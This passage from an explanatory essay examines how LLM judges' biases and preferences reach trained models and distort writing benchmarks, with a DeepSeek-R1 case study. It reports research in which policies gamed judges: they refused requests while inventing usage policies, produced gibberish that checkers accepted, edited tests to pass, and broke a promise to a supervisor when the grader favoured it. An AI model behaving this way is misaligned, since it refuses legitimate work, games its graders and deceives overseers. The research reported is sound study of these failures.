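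When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose too, but the policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. Judged by the scores alone, the training would have looked successful. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even though its prompt contained a rule against outputs designed to win them. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the second version of Arena-Hard and supplied none of the training scores. On the creative writing prompts, the Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

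Authors who train on one judge and test on another need to show that the two don't share weaknesses. This is less of a concern for DeepWriter, because Wang and colleagues didn't use any judge's scores as a training reward.

### An evaluation averages over many texts

Authors may say instead that a judge is too noisy to score one story but accurate enough over a whole benchmark. A simple model of the judge's score for text $i$ is

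$$s_i = q_i + b + e_i$$

where $q_i$ is the text's true quality, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is a random error. Suppose the random error is typically 2 points on a ten-point scale, which is terrible for judging a single story. Over 1,000 texts, the standard error of the average is $2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.06. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.09, so even this judge could detect a gap of 0.3 points. The bias does not shrink. If $b$ is half a point, the average is half a point too high whether the benchmark has ten texts or a million.

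A judge's bias cancels in a comparison if it affects both models equally, but not if it favours a style that one model uses more. Suppose the judge adds half a point to any text with headings, and the old model uses headings in 20% of its texts while the new one uses them in 80%. The new model gains 0.3 points on the old one without writing any better. Scoring 100,000 texts instead of 1,000 would cut the standard error from 0.09 to 0.009, which would only make the wrong answer look more certain. AlpacaEval's bias towards long answers worked this way, and averaging over hundreds of instructions did not remove it.

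Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gehrmann asked several language models whether the claims in a summary could be traced to the source article. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, but no prompted model matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

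The larger problem with this defence is that training averages too. Each update draws on many texts, and a run contains hundreds of updates. Suppose a judge gives only pass or fail, wrongly passes a fraction $\rho^+$ of bad texts and wrongly fails a fraction $\rho^-$ of good ones. A bad text then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a good one earns $1-\rho^-$. The policy learns from the difference:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

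If the judge gets 40% of each kind wrong at random, $J$ is 0.2. The signal is a fifth as strong as a perfect judge's but still points in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while training a Qwen model in mathematics. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30%.

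Errors that follow a pattern are much worse. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals using a deliberately corrupted checker. One version of the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to put the word in front of mostly sound working, and its progress stalled. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write something resembling Python code and make up the output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.

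Averaging therefore can't explain why a judge would be fit for testing but not for training. Random error does limited damage in both. Bias harms both, but training more, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of training. In an evaluation, the texts are already finished, so the bias doesn't grow. Authors who appeal to averaging so end up relying on the argument about pressure.

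A narrower version of the averaging defence holds up better, because a judge's scores can be more accurate across a whole set of answers than among answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across the whole set and at 0.27 within a single prompt. It chose the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing by its scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

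Most of the overall agreement between the judge and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected that, but this agreement doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to a prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. Asking it to compare pairs directly reduced the ties and, in a test on 7,000 pairs, raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. The advantage did not hold in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget.

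Common reinforcement learning methods compare several outputs for the same prompt, which this judge mostly could not do well. An author could reasonably doubt a judge's choice between two drafts of the isekai story and still trust its average scores. But Landesberg did not train models or test how well the judge ranked models. The overall correlation of 0.47 does not show that the judge ranks models well, because the agreement came mainly from differences between prompts.

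There is some reason to trust a judge's average scores even when its individual verdicts are unreliable. If a judge prefers the better model's text on just 55% of 1,000 prompts, the expected total is 550 wins, and chance typically moves it by only about 16. Training can accumulate the same weak signal, though more slowly. So this defence best fits authors who refused to let a judge pick individual texts, such as the best of four drafts for a training example, and then used it to compare whole models.

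### A good measure can be a bad reward

A small open experiment on school mathematics shows that a rule can measure a model's answers well without being good for training the model. The experimenter tried three rules for deciding whether a half-billion-parameter model had solved a problem: the correct number had to be the last number in the answer, appear anywhere in the text, or appear inside the tags that the prompt had asked for. On 500 answers, the last-number rule was clearly the best measure. It credited 91% of the correct answers, and 96% of the answers it credited were correct.

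The experimenter then trained a separate copy of the model with each rule as the reward and tested each copy in two ways. In one test, the copy always chose the most probable next word, and a language model checked the final answers. In the other, the copy sampled each word according to its probability, and the experimenter checked the answers with the last-number rule.

| Reward rule | F1 as a measure | Accuracy, most probable words | Accuracy, sampled words |
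|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 46% | 26.5% |
| Last number | 0.938 | 32% | 32.5% |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.813 | 46% | 34.3% |
| Number inside tags | 0.473 | 48% | 28.2% |

The best measure produced the worst model in the first test. But that test had only 50 problems, so the drop from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven problems, and the experimenter ran each version only once. In the second test, the last-number rule came second, and all three trained models beat the untrained one. The experiment usefully illustrates that a better measure can produce a worse model, but it is weak evidence that this is common. It also shows why a model shouldn't be evaluated with the same reward used to train it. When the tag rule was used for both, measured accuracy rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of answers with correct tags rose from 42% to 89% over the same period, which probably accounts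 for much of the gain.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, provide stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics, using a small language model to recheck answers that a rule had rejected. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning this checker raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. Yet the trained model's best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3 with the original checker and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one, barely above the 55.0 from the rule alone. After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned checker, the model had learned to produce answers such as a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted.

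Accuracy did not cause this, since another checker, which gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was more accurate than either of those two and kept working throughout training. The checkers' accuracy on fixed answers did not predict which one would fail.

A measure can also be perfectly accurate and still teach slowly. Suppose one judge gives four drafts of the isekai story scores of 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04, in exactly the right order. Another gives them 3, 8, 5 and 9, with the middle two the wrong way round. The first judge is better for ranking, but the policy learns from the differences between scores, and here they are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that when the variance of the rewards is low, the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

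$$\left(\mathrm{Var}[r]\right)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum time tenfold.

In one test, researchers took a reward that they treated as the truth and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed reward still ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly and spread their scores more widely. The less accurate models have this advantage early in training. In longer runs, their benefit levels off sooner, and reward hacking can reverse it.

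Some errors even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which training pushes each output up or down by its probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's current average. For example, a policy might write a competent but dull story 60% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise. If an accurate judge scores these stories 0.5, 1 and 0 respectively, the average is 0.31. The push towards dull stories is $0.6 \times 0.19$, or 0.114, while the push towards excellent ones is $0.01 \times 0.69$, or about 0.007. The policy therefore shifts towards dull stories and may keep writing them for a long time.

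If the judge wrongly gives the dull story 0, the average falls to 0.01. The push on dull stories becomes slightly negative (−0.006), and the push towards excellent ones is 0.0099. This judge measures quality less accurately because it can't tell a dull story from a bad one, but its score works better as a reward for training this policy.

Accuracy still matters when a judge supplies the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. At accuracies between or near these, the same judge can improve one policy and stop another from improving.

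Given these results, authors can reasonably say "we trust this judge as a measure but not as a reward". To show that a particular judge is a good measure, though, they need evidence that it agrees with readers on the kind of text their new model writes. Older evidence may not transfer. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, even though nobody had trained against it. Authors also can't use this defence if their method section says that judges disagree with readers, because that is an objection to the judge as a measure.

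### What a judge's score can show, given the reason for refusing it

Cost is the easiest reason to reconcile with a judge-based result. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, a full training run required the judge to grade more than a million outputs, while the final test used 1,000. A team may be able to afford the test but not the training. But authors who give this reason have not shown that training on the judge would have failed, so they can't present their method as the only one that could have worked.

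In the DeepWriter paper, Wang and colleagues give several objections to reinforcement learning. One, its expense, is compatible with using LLM judges in the evaluation. Another, the lack of good reward models, is not, unless they can explain why the judges were good enough to show that the writing had improved but not good enough to reward it. The evaluation had no human ratings, so the scores show only that two language models preferred DeepWriter's texts to those of some competitors.

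The table applies the same reasoning to each of the five reasons for refusing a score. If a paper gives several reasons, each needs its own verdict.

| Reason for refusing the score | Does it count against the judge in the results? | What a higher score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing has no ground truth | Only if the authors believe that nothing can stand in for a correct answer | That the judge prefers the new texts, and that readers would too if the judge predicts their preferences well |
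| Judges agree poorly with people | Yes, unless the errors are random and favour neither model | Only the judge's preference, until human ratings support more |
| A policy would exploit the judge | Not if training rewarded neither this judge's preferences nor those of a judge with the same flaws | A real improvement, if the judge agrees with people on such texts and the team tried few versions |
| Training on a judge costs too much or is unstable | No | As much as the judge's agreement with people supports, but not that training on it would have failed |
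| The authors reserved the judge for testing | No, if they did keep it out of training | As much as the judge's agreement with people supports, if any training judge has different weaknesses |

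## Trace how the judge's preferences could have reached the model

A team that never used a judge's score as a reward may still have trained its model towards that judge's preferences. The judge may have written training examples, chosen which ones to keep, or picked the better of two answers, and each of these tasks can pass them on. A reader can check for this by noting which models took part in each step of the training pipeline and how they are related to the evaluation judge. These details are often in an appendix.

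In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. It contained rules about honesty and harm, plus a preference for six particular cheeses, which was included to make learning easy to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents about the rules, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions where the rules applied, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. If another Claude model then praised the trained model's character, its verdict would hardly be independent. The cheese test avoids this problem because the model picks one of two cheeses, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer.

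### Text written by the judge or its relatives

Many teams fine-tune a small model on a stronger model's answers, then use the stronger model or a closely related one to judge the result. The small model picks up the stronger model's tone and layout along with the content, and the judge may reward the resemblance. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Arena-Hard's) measured the size of this effect.

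They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The students were Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, in versions without earlier instruction training because that training might have included another model's text. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

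Write $W(i,j)$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of teacher $i$. For two teachers, the preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-W(i,j)}{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-W(j,i)}{W(j,j)+W(j,i)}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. Both judges evaluate the same answers, so better writing alone does not raise the score.

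With GPT-4o and Gemini as the two teachers, the average score was 23.6% for Mistral and 27.9% for Qwen. With Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The score only detects differences between judges, so the near-zero result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were fair. If they favor the same style, both could overrate both students and the score would still be zero.

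Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the connection between judge and student, using Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini:

| How the judge was connected to the student | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training text | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text wrote the training text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote the text | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a newer series wrote the text | 2.8% |
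| The judge only chose between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| The student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

Leakage was almost as strong after an extra generation, so a paper that names only the immediate source of its data may leave out the important connection. The low figure for different series is harder to interpret because the judges there were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and weaker judges may be noisier. When the team diluted the training text with human writing or other models' text, the score fell roughly in proportion, and they found no safe threshold.

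The judges weren't recognising their students' writing, since they did about as well as guessing or worse when asked to identify it. But a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. To find out which traces mattered, the team had another model rewrite the answers. Removing stylistic habits cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Leakage was also stronger on writing and programming questions than on mathematics, which is a concern for anyone evaluating stories.

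Readers may share a judge's preference for a certain style, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Human labels help show whether it is. Li, Sun and colleagues collected pairs that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly preferred the other one. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3 points. Prompting it to be fair did not help.

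Newer judges still favour their own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Let $r_{kj}$ be the position that judge $k$ gives to the answer from model $j$, where 1 is best. With $J$ judges, the self-preference of model $j$ is

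$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank that answer 3.5 on average, $D_j$ is 1.5. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Removing the scoring rubric did not eliminate the effect, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. The other judges included a sibling of each model, so if siblings rank answers similarly, the true figure is higher.

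*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model more than the annotators and unrelated judges did. The bias was clearest on overall quality and naturalness, the two criteria closest to what people mean by good writing.

Not every test finds leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude's preferences were leaking, a Claude judge's scores should have diverged from other judges' scores as the number of examples increased. No judge met the team's criterion for bias. However, the criterion was strict, requiring a clear effect in both models,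 and the test used only 200 scenarios. The judges also answered yes-or-no questions and used scales with few levels, which leave less room for taste than asking which story is better.

Judges' preferences can also lower a model's score. The two Llama judges in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) initially preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, and fine-tuning the smaller judge on human text removed its bias. A policy trained on human stories may therefore score lower than one trained on a chatbot's stories because of a preference that readers wouldn't share.

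It helps to list every model that wrote a paper's training text, including prompts and plans. GPT-4o, for example, wrote some of DeepWriter's prompts and later judged DeepWriter on HelloBench. It also helps to include what is known about the starting model, since a model that already follows instructions may have learned from another company's chatbot.

Testing for this route requires at least one unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026) describes a useful comparison that takes how much the related judge prefers the trained model to a rival and subtracts how much unrelated judges prefer it. If the related judge gives the two models 8.0 and 7.0 while the unrelated judges average 7.2 and 6.9, the difference is 1.0 minus 0.3, or 0.7 points. This method cancels out any general tendency of the related judge to score high or low. *CoEval* excludes judges made by the same company as the model being tested,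 but this rule alone would let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model that was trained on GPT-4o's answers. The exclusion also needs to cover whoever made the training text.

### Filtering by a judge

A team can avoid training on text the judge wrote and still use the judge to select its training examples. Suppose people write thousands of isekai stories, and the judge's score for each is the sum of its quality and a bonus for features that only this judge rewards. Suppose also that the two parts vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point. If the team keeps the top-scoring half, its average score is about 1.13 points above that of the full set, but its average quality is only 0.56 points higher. The rest of the increase comes from the bonus. A model that imitates the selected stories can learn both the quality and the features behind the bonus, and if the same judge does the evaluation,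 both will raise the model's score.

The risk depends on the judge's task. Its preferences have much more influence when it selects the more engaging story than when it compares a mathematical answer with a reference. Words such as "filtered", "high-quality subset" and "rejection sampling" (generating several answers and keeping those that pass a check) are a reason to check who or what did the selecting. In the clearest case so far, Lei and colleagues used WritingBench's critic to select examples and then to grade the results. Choosing which checkpoint to publish by its test score has a similar effect.

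As a simple control, researchers can train a second model on a random selection of the same size. If the model trained on filtered data beats it according to the judge that did the filtering, but not according to unrelated judges or readers, the model mostly learned that judge's preferences. Researchers can also compare the accepted and rejected examples before any training. If the accepted stories are much longer or contain far more headings, the filter could pass on a preference for length or headings.

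### Preference pairs labelled by a judge

Developers can use a language model instead of people to label the pairs of answers that fit a reward model or train the policy directly. Training on these labels reinforces the policy's own habits that the judge prefers, even if the policy is never trained on text the judge wrote.

In Li, Sun and colleagues' experiment, this route leaked much less than imitation, scoring 5.2% compared with 23.6%. The students had first learned from human-written examples. The judges then labelled pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of such pairs without a separate reward model. The 5.2% score may not be typical of every use of labels, because a reward model fitted to the same labels can keep scoring new answers for hundreds of updates, giving the policy many more chances to find what the judge overrates.

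*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to label training data and another to evaluate the results. A large ranking model was trained on the first judge's labels and then used to train a smaller one. The second judge scored the smaller model at 0.771 and the larger one at 0.577, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper's explanation is that the larger model had enough capacity to learn the first judge's quirks, while the smaller one learned mostly general patterns. This remains a hypothesis because the two models also had different designs. The paper acknowledges that the models underlying the two judges probably learned from much of the same web text and so share some biases.

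A paper that reports "preference data" should state who chose the preferred answers, and "AI feedback" usually means that a language model did. To test how the labeller affected the model, researchers can relabel a sample of the pairs using people or an unrelated judge, train a second policy on the new labels, and compare both policies using a judge that labelled neither set. Counting how many labels change is easier but less informative, because a few consistent changes (always towards longer answers, for example) can matter more than many random ones.

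### Rubrics and prompts borrowed from the benchmark

Two unrelated judges can reward the same things if researchers give them the same instructions. If a team trains on the isekai rubric with one judge and evaluates with another, the score will rise once the policy drops stock phrases. Both judges may have applied the rubric correctly. But if dull characters bother readers more than stock phrases do, and the rubric doesn't mention characters, the writing may have improved very little.

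The usual contamination checks don't catch this because they search the training data for passages that also appear in the test. That can reveal copied questions, but a grading prompt affects the labels or rewards without appearing in the text the policy learns from. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that overlap checks struggle with paraphrases and cannot establish whether two models make independent judgments.

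The best evidence comes from comparing the wording of the training prompt with that of the benchmark's prompt, including the criteria, the scale and any instructions about order or length. If the paper omits its training prompt, phrases such as "following the format of" or "adapted from" may show where the prompt came from. A direct test is to have someone who hasn't seen the original rubric write new criteria for the same quality, then have the same evaluation judge rescore the old and new models. If the gain largely disappears, it was specific to the old rubric.

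### A general habit of pleasing graders

All of these routes involve a particular judge, its relatives or its instructions, so using an unrelated judge with a new rubric would block most of them. But it might not stop a model that has learned to work out what any grader scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

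Ordinary behaviour can't reveal reward-seeking when graders and users want the same thing. The team therefore set the two against each other:

1. They chose a pair of harmless alternatives in computer code, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of documents, including fake memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users, OpenAI's leadership or European law.
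3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each option appeared.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of option $f$ when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. Both authorities have to appear, because in early trials with only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The team tested the method on models it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader on three of four tests.

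They then applied it to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

The largest shift involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time with the first version and 24% with the second. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

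Training on flawed rewards had a similar effect. Another organisation had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by editing the tests. On a choice between two ways of building a list, the trained model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

This matters for papers that avoid learned rewards, because a model can acquire the habit from rule-based rewards. But whether the habit carries over to writing is an open question, so it doesn't follow that o3 wrote stories to please literary judges. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested, nearly all short coding problems, and the trend comes from a single training run.

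A reader can look for long reinforcement learning runs, including those behind the starting model, and for benchmark prompts that make it obvious that a grader will read the answer. The easiest test is to state in the prompt that the grader likes headings and the user wants plain prose, then swap their preferences. But some models recognised such prompts as tests, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Fine-tuning on documents is meant to avoid this problem, but it requires access to the model's weights and about 20 million tokens of text for each copy of the model. Even then, finding no effect may only mean that the model failed to recall the documents while working.

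### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, then a reward model

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model known for learning mathematics and programming from verifiable rewards. DeepSeek rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies exploit them in long training runs and retraining them takes a lot of resources. According to the paper, dependable reward models are also "difficult to construct for certain tasks, such as writing". DeepSeek still used a learned reward model for general helpfulness, and the paper's supplement gives enough detail to trace how judges' preferences could have entered at each stage.

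The raw model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek's team added no synthetic text at this stage but noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. An OpenAI model later served as the evaluation judge, so even the earliest stage of training has a faint connection to the judge.

Training the raw model with rule-based rewards alone produced R1-Zero, which reasoned well but gave answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, the team took thousands of R1-Zero's solutions and had DeepSeek-V3 (the company's general chatbot) and human annotators make them more readable. They then went back to the raw model and fine-tuned it on the edited solutions, which produced a checkpoint called Dev1. They trained Dev1 into Dev2 using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and a bonus for staying in one language.

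The team produced Dev3 by fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples that had passed a correctness check. DeepSeek-V3 did some of these checks by comparing the answer with a reference. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. Many of these came from DeepSeek-V3's own training data, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning for some of them. Dev3 had therefore learned from text that DeepSeek-V3 wrote or selected, although human annotators also checked part of it.

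The final stage introduced the reward model. To train it, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 which of two answers was better, using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which tells the judge to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order randomised. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers, which left 66,000 pairs. The reward model therefore learned to predict which answer DeepSeek-V3 would prefer if it were Arena-Hard's judge.

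The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the team used preference-based rewards only in the final 400. They explain that more steps "may lead to reward hacking". The supplement describes a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

For the evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo judged both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The table shows selected results from each checkpoint:

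| Benchmark | Scored by | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | Dev3 to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | LLM judge | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | +16.7 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | Rules | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | +5.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Answer key | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |
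| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | Answer key | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 | +0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Answer key | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Answer key | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.7 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | Tests | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | +283 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | Tests | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | +8.5 |

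The final stage raised the two judged scores far more than the knowledge scores. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a helpfulness reward that worked as intended. The reward was meant to make answers more useful, and clearer answers don't help a model pass a multiple-choice science exam. The flat knowledge scores are about equally likely under both explanations, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

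The judged scores have the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3 supplied the preferences for training and GPT-4 Turbo supplied the verdicts for testing, and on Arena-Hard their instructions were much the same. Both models would rate a more helpful answer highly, but they would also do so for an answer with some feature that they both overrate and readers don't care about, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two cases.

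An earlier step shows how strongly presentation can affect these benchmarks. Between R1-Zero and Dev1, AlpacaEval rose by 25.4 points and Arena-Hard by 23.4, while GPQA fell by nearly 10 and AIME by nearly 19. Dev1 was worse at science and mathematics but much easier to read. People value readability too, so the judge wasn't wrong to reward it, but a score can rise by 25 points without better reasoning.

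There is good evidence that the final stage also brought real improvements. IF-Eval, which uses rules rather than a judge to check whether an answer follows instructions about its form, rose by 5.2 points. The Codeforces and Aider gains are also hard to attribute to a judge, but they are weaker evidence for the helpfulness reward because the same stage included rule-based rewards for programming. The table can't show which rewards produced which gains because there are no published scores from step 1,300, just before the preference-based rewards began.

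There is also no sign that borrowing Arena-Hard's prompt helped on Arena-Hard in particular. The final stage closed 68% of the gap to a perfect score on Arena-Hard and 67% on AlpacaEval, which uses a different prompt. If the policy had mainly learned to satisfy Arena-Hard's wording, it should have improved more on Arena-Hard. The comparison can't rule out that preferences shared by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo raised both scores, since GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks.

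Human votes are the strongest evidence in the model's favour. A week after its release in January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model. The ranking was adjusted for length and formatting, so voters evidently liked R1's answers for more than their appearance. This supports the claim that R1 was a very good model. But voters never compared R1 with Dev3, so their votes don't show how much of the 25.5-point rise on AlpacaEval readers would have noticed.

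Two experiments would help separate the explanations. DeepSeek could train a second version from step 1,300 for another 400 steps without the preference-based rewards, which would isolate their effect on every benchmark. It could also have people compare answers from Dev3 and R1 to a few hundred ordinary requests. If people preferred R1 about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did, leakage would be a minor concern. If they were nearly indifferent, most of the rise would reflect the automated judges' preferences.

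## Estimate how much optimisation the judge has been under

A judge's preferences can reach a model through light filtering of its training data or through a thousand updates that reward high scores from the judge. Both are leakage, but the second justifies much more doubt about the final score. Suppose a judge gives an average of 8.5 out of 10 to isekai stories from a model whose developers had never used that judge. If the judge had also supplied the reward for 1,000 training steps, the same 8.5 would be much weaker evidence of good writing, because training would have raised the score whether or not the stories improved. The extreme case is the honesty test that became useless once training rewarded passing it.

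### Four ways for a score to stop tracking quality

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure affects every inexact measure, because selecting for a score also selects for the errors in it. If a judge's marks for drafts of the isekai story vary by a point or so at random, the draft with the highest mark is probably good and probably also lucky. *Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches texts unlike those for which the score matched the quality. Among ordinary stories, the ones with more vivid imagery may well be better, so a judge that rewards imagery ranks them correctly. That relationship no longer holds when a policy puts three metaphors in every sentence.

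*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares regressional failure to picking basketball players by height alone. It calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt, with little warning in the ordinary range.

*Causal* failure comes from changing something that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, careful writers may tend to write longer stories, so that care leads to both length and quality. Telling a model to write 3,000 words instead of 1,000 then adds length without care, even though 3,000 words is an ordinary length for a story.

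In *adversarial* failure, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the (possibly legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In writing, the nearest equivalent is text addressed to the judge. For example, Jia and colleagues saw models append long explanations of how perfectly a story met the request. It is debatable whether a trained policy counts as an agent with goals, but training favours such text and the judge's score is wrong either way.

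### The best of 16 drafts

Regressional failure is the only kind simple enough to calculate. Let $X$ be a draft's quality and $Z$ the judge's error, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's score is $U = X + Z$. A developer generates 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

1. The variance of $U$ is 2, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The winning draft's score is therefore about $1.77 \times 1.41$, or 2.5 points above average.
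2. $X$ and $Z$ have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given total. The winning draft's quality is about 1.25 points above average, and the other 1.25 points are error.
3. The selection has moved the distribution of texts by about 1.8 nats.

The last figure is a *KL divergence*, a common measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$:

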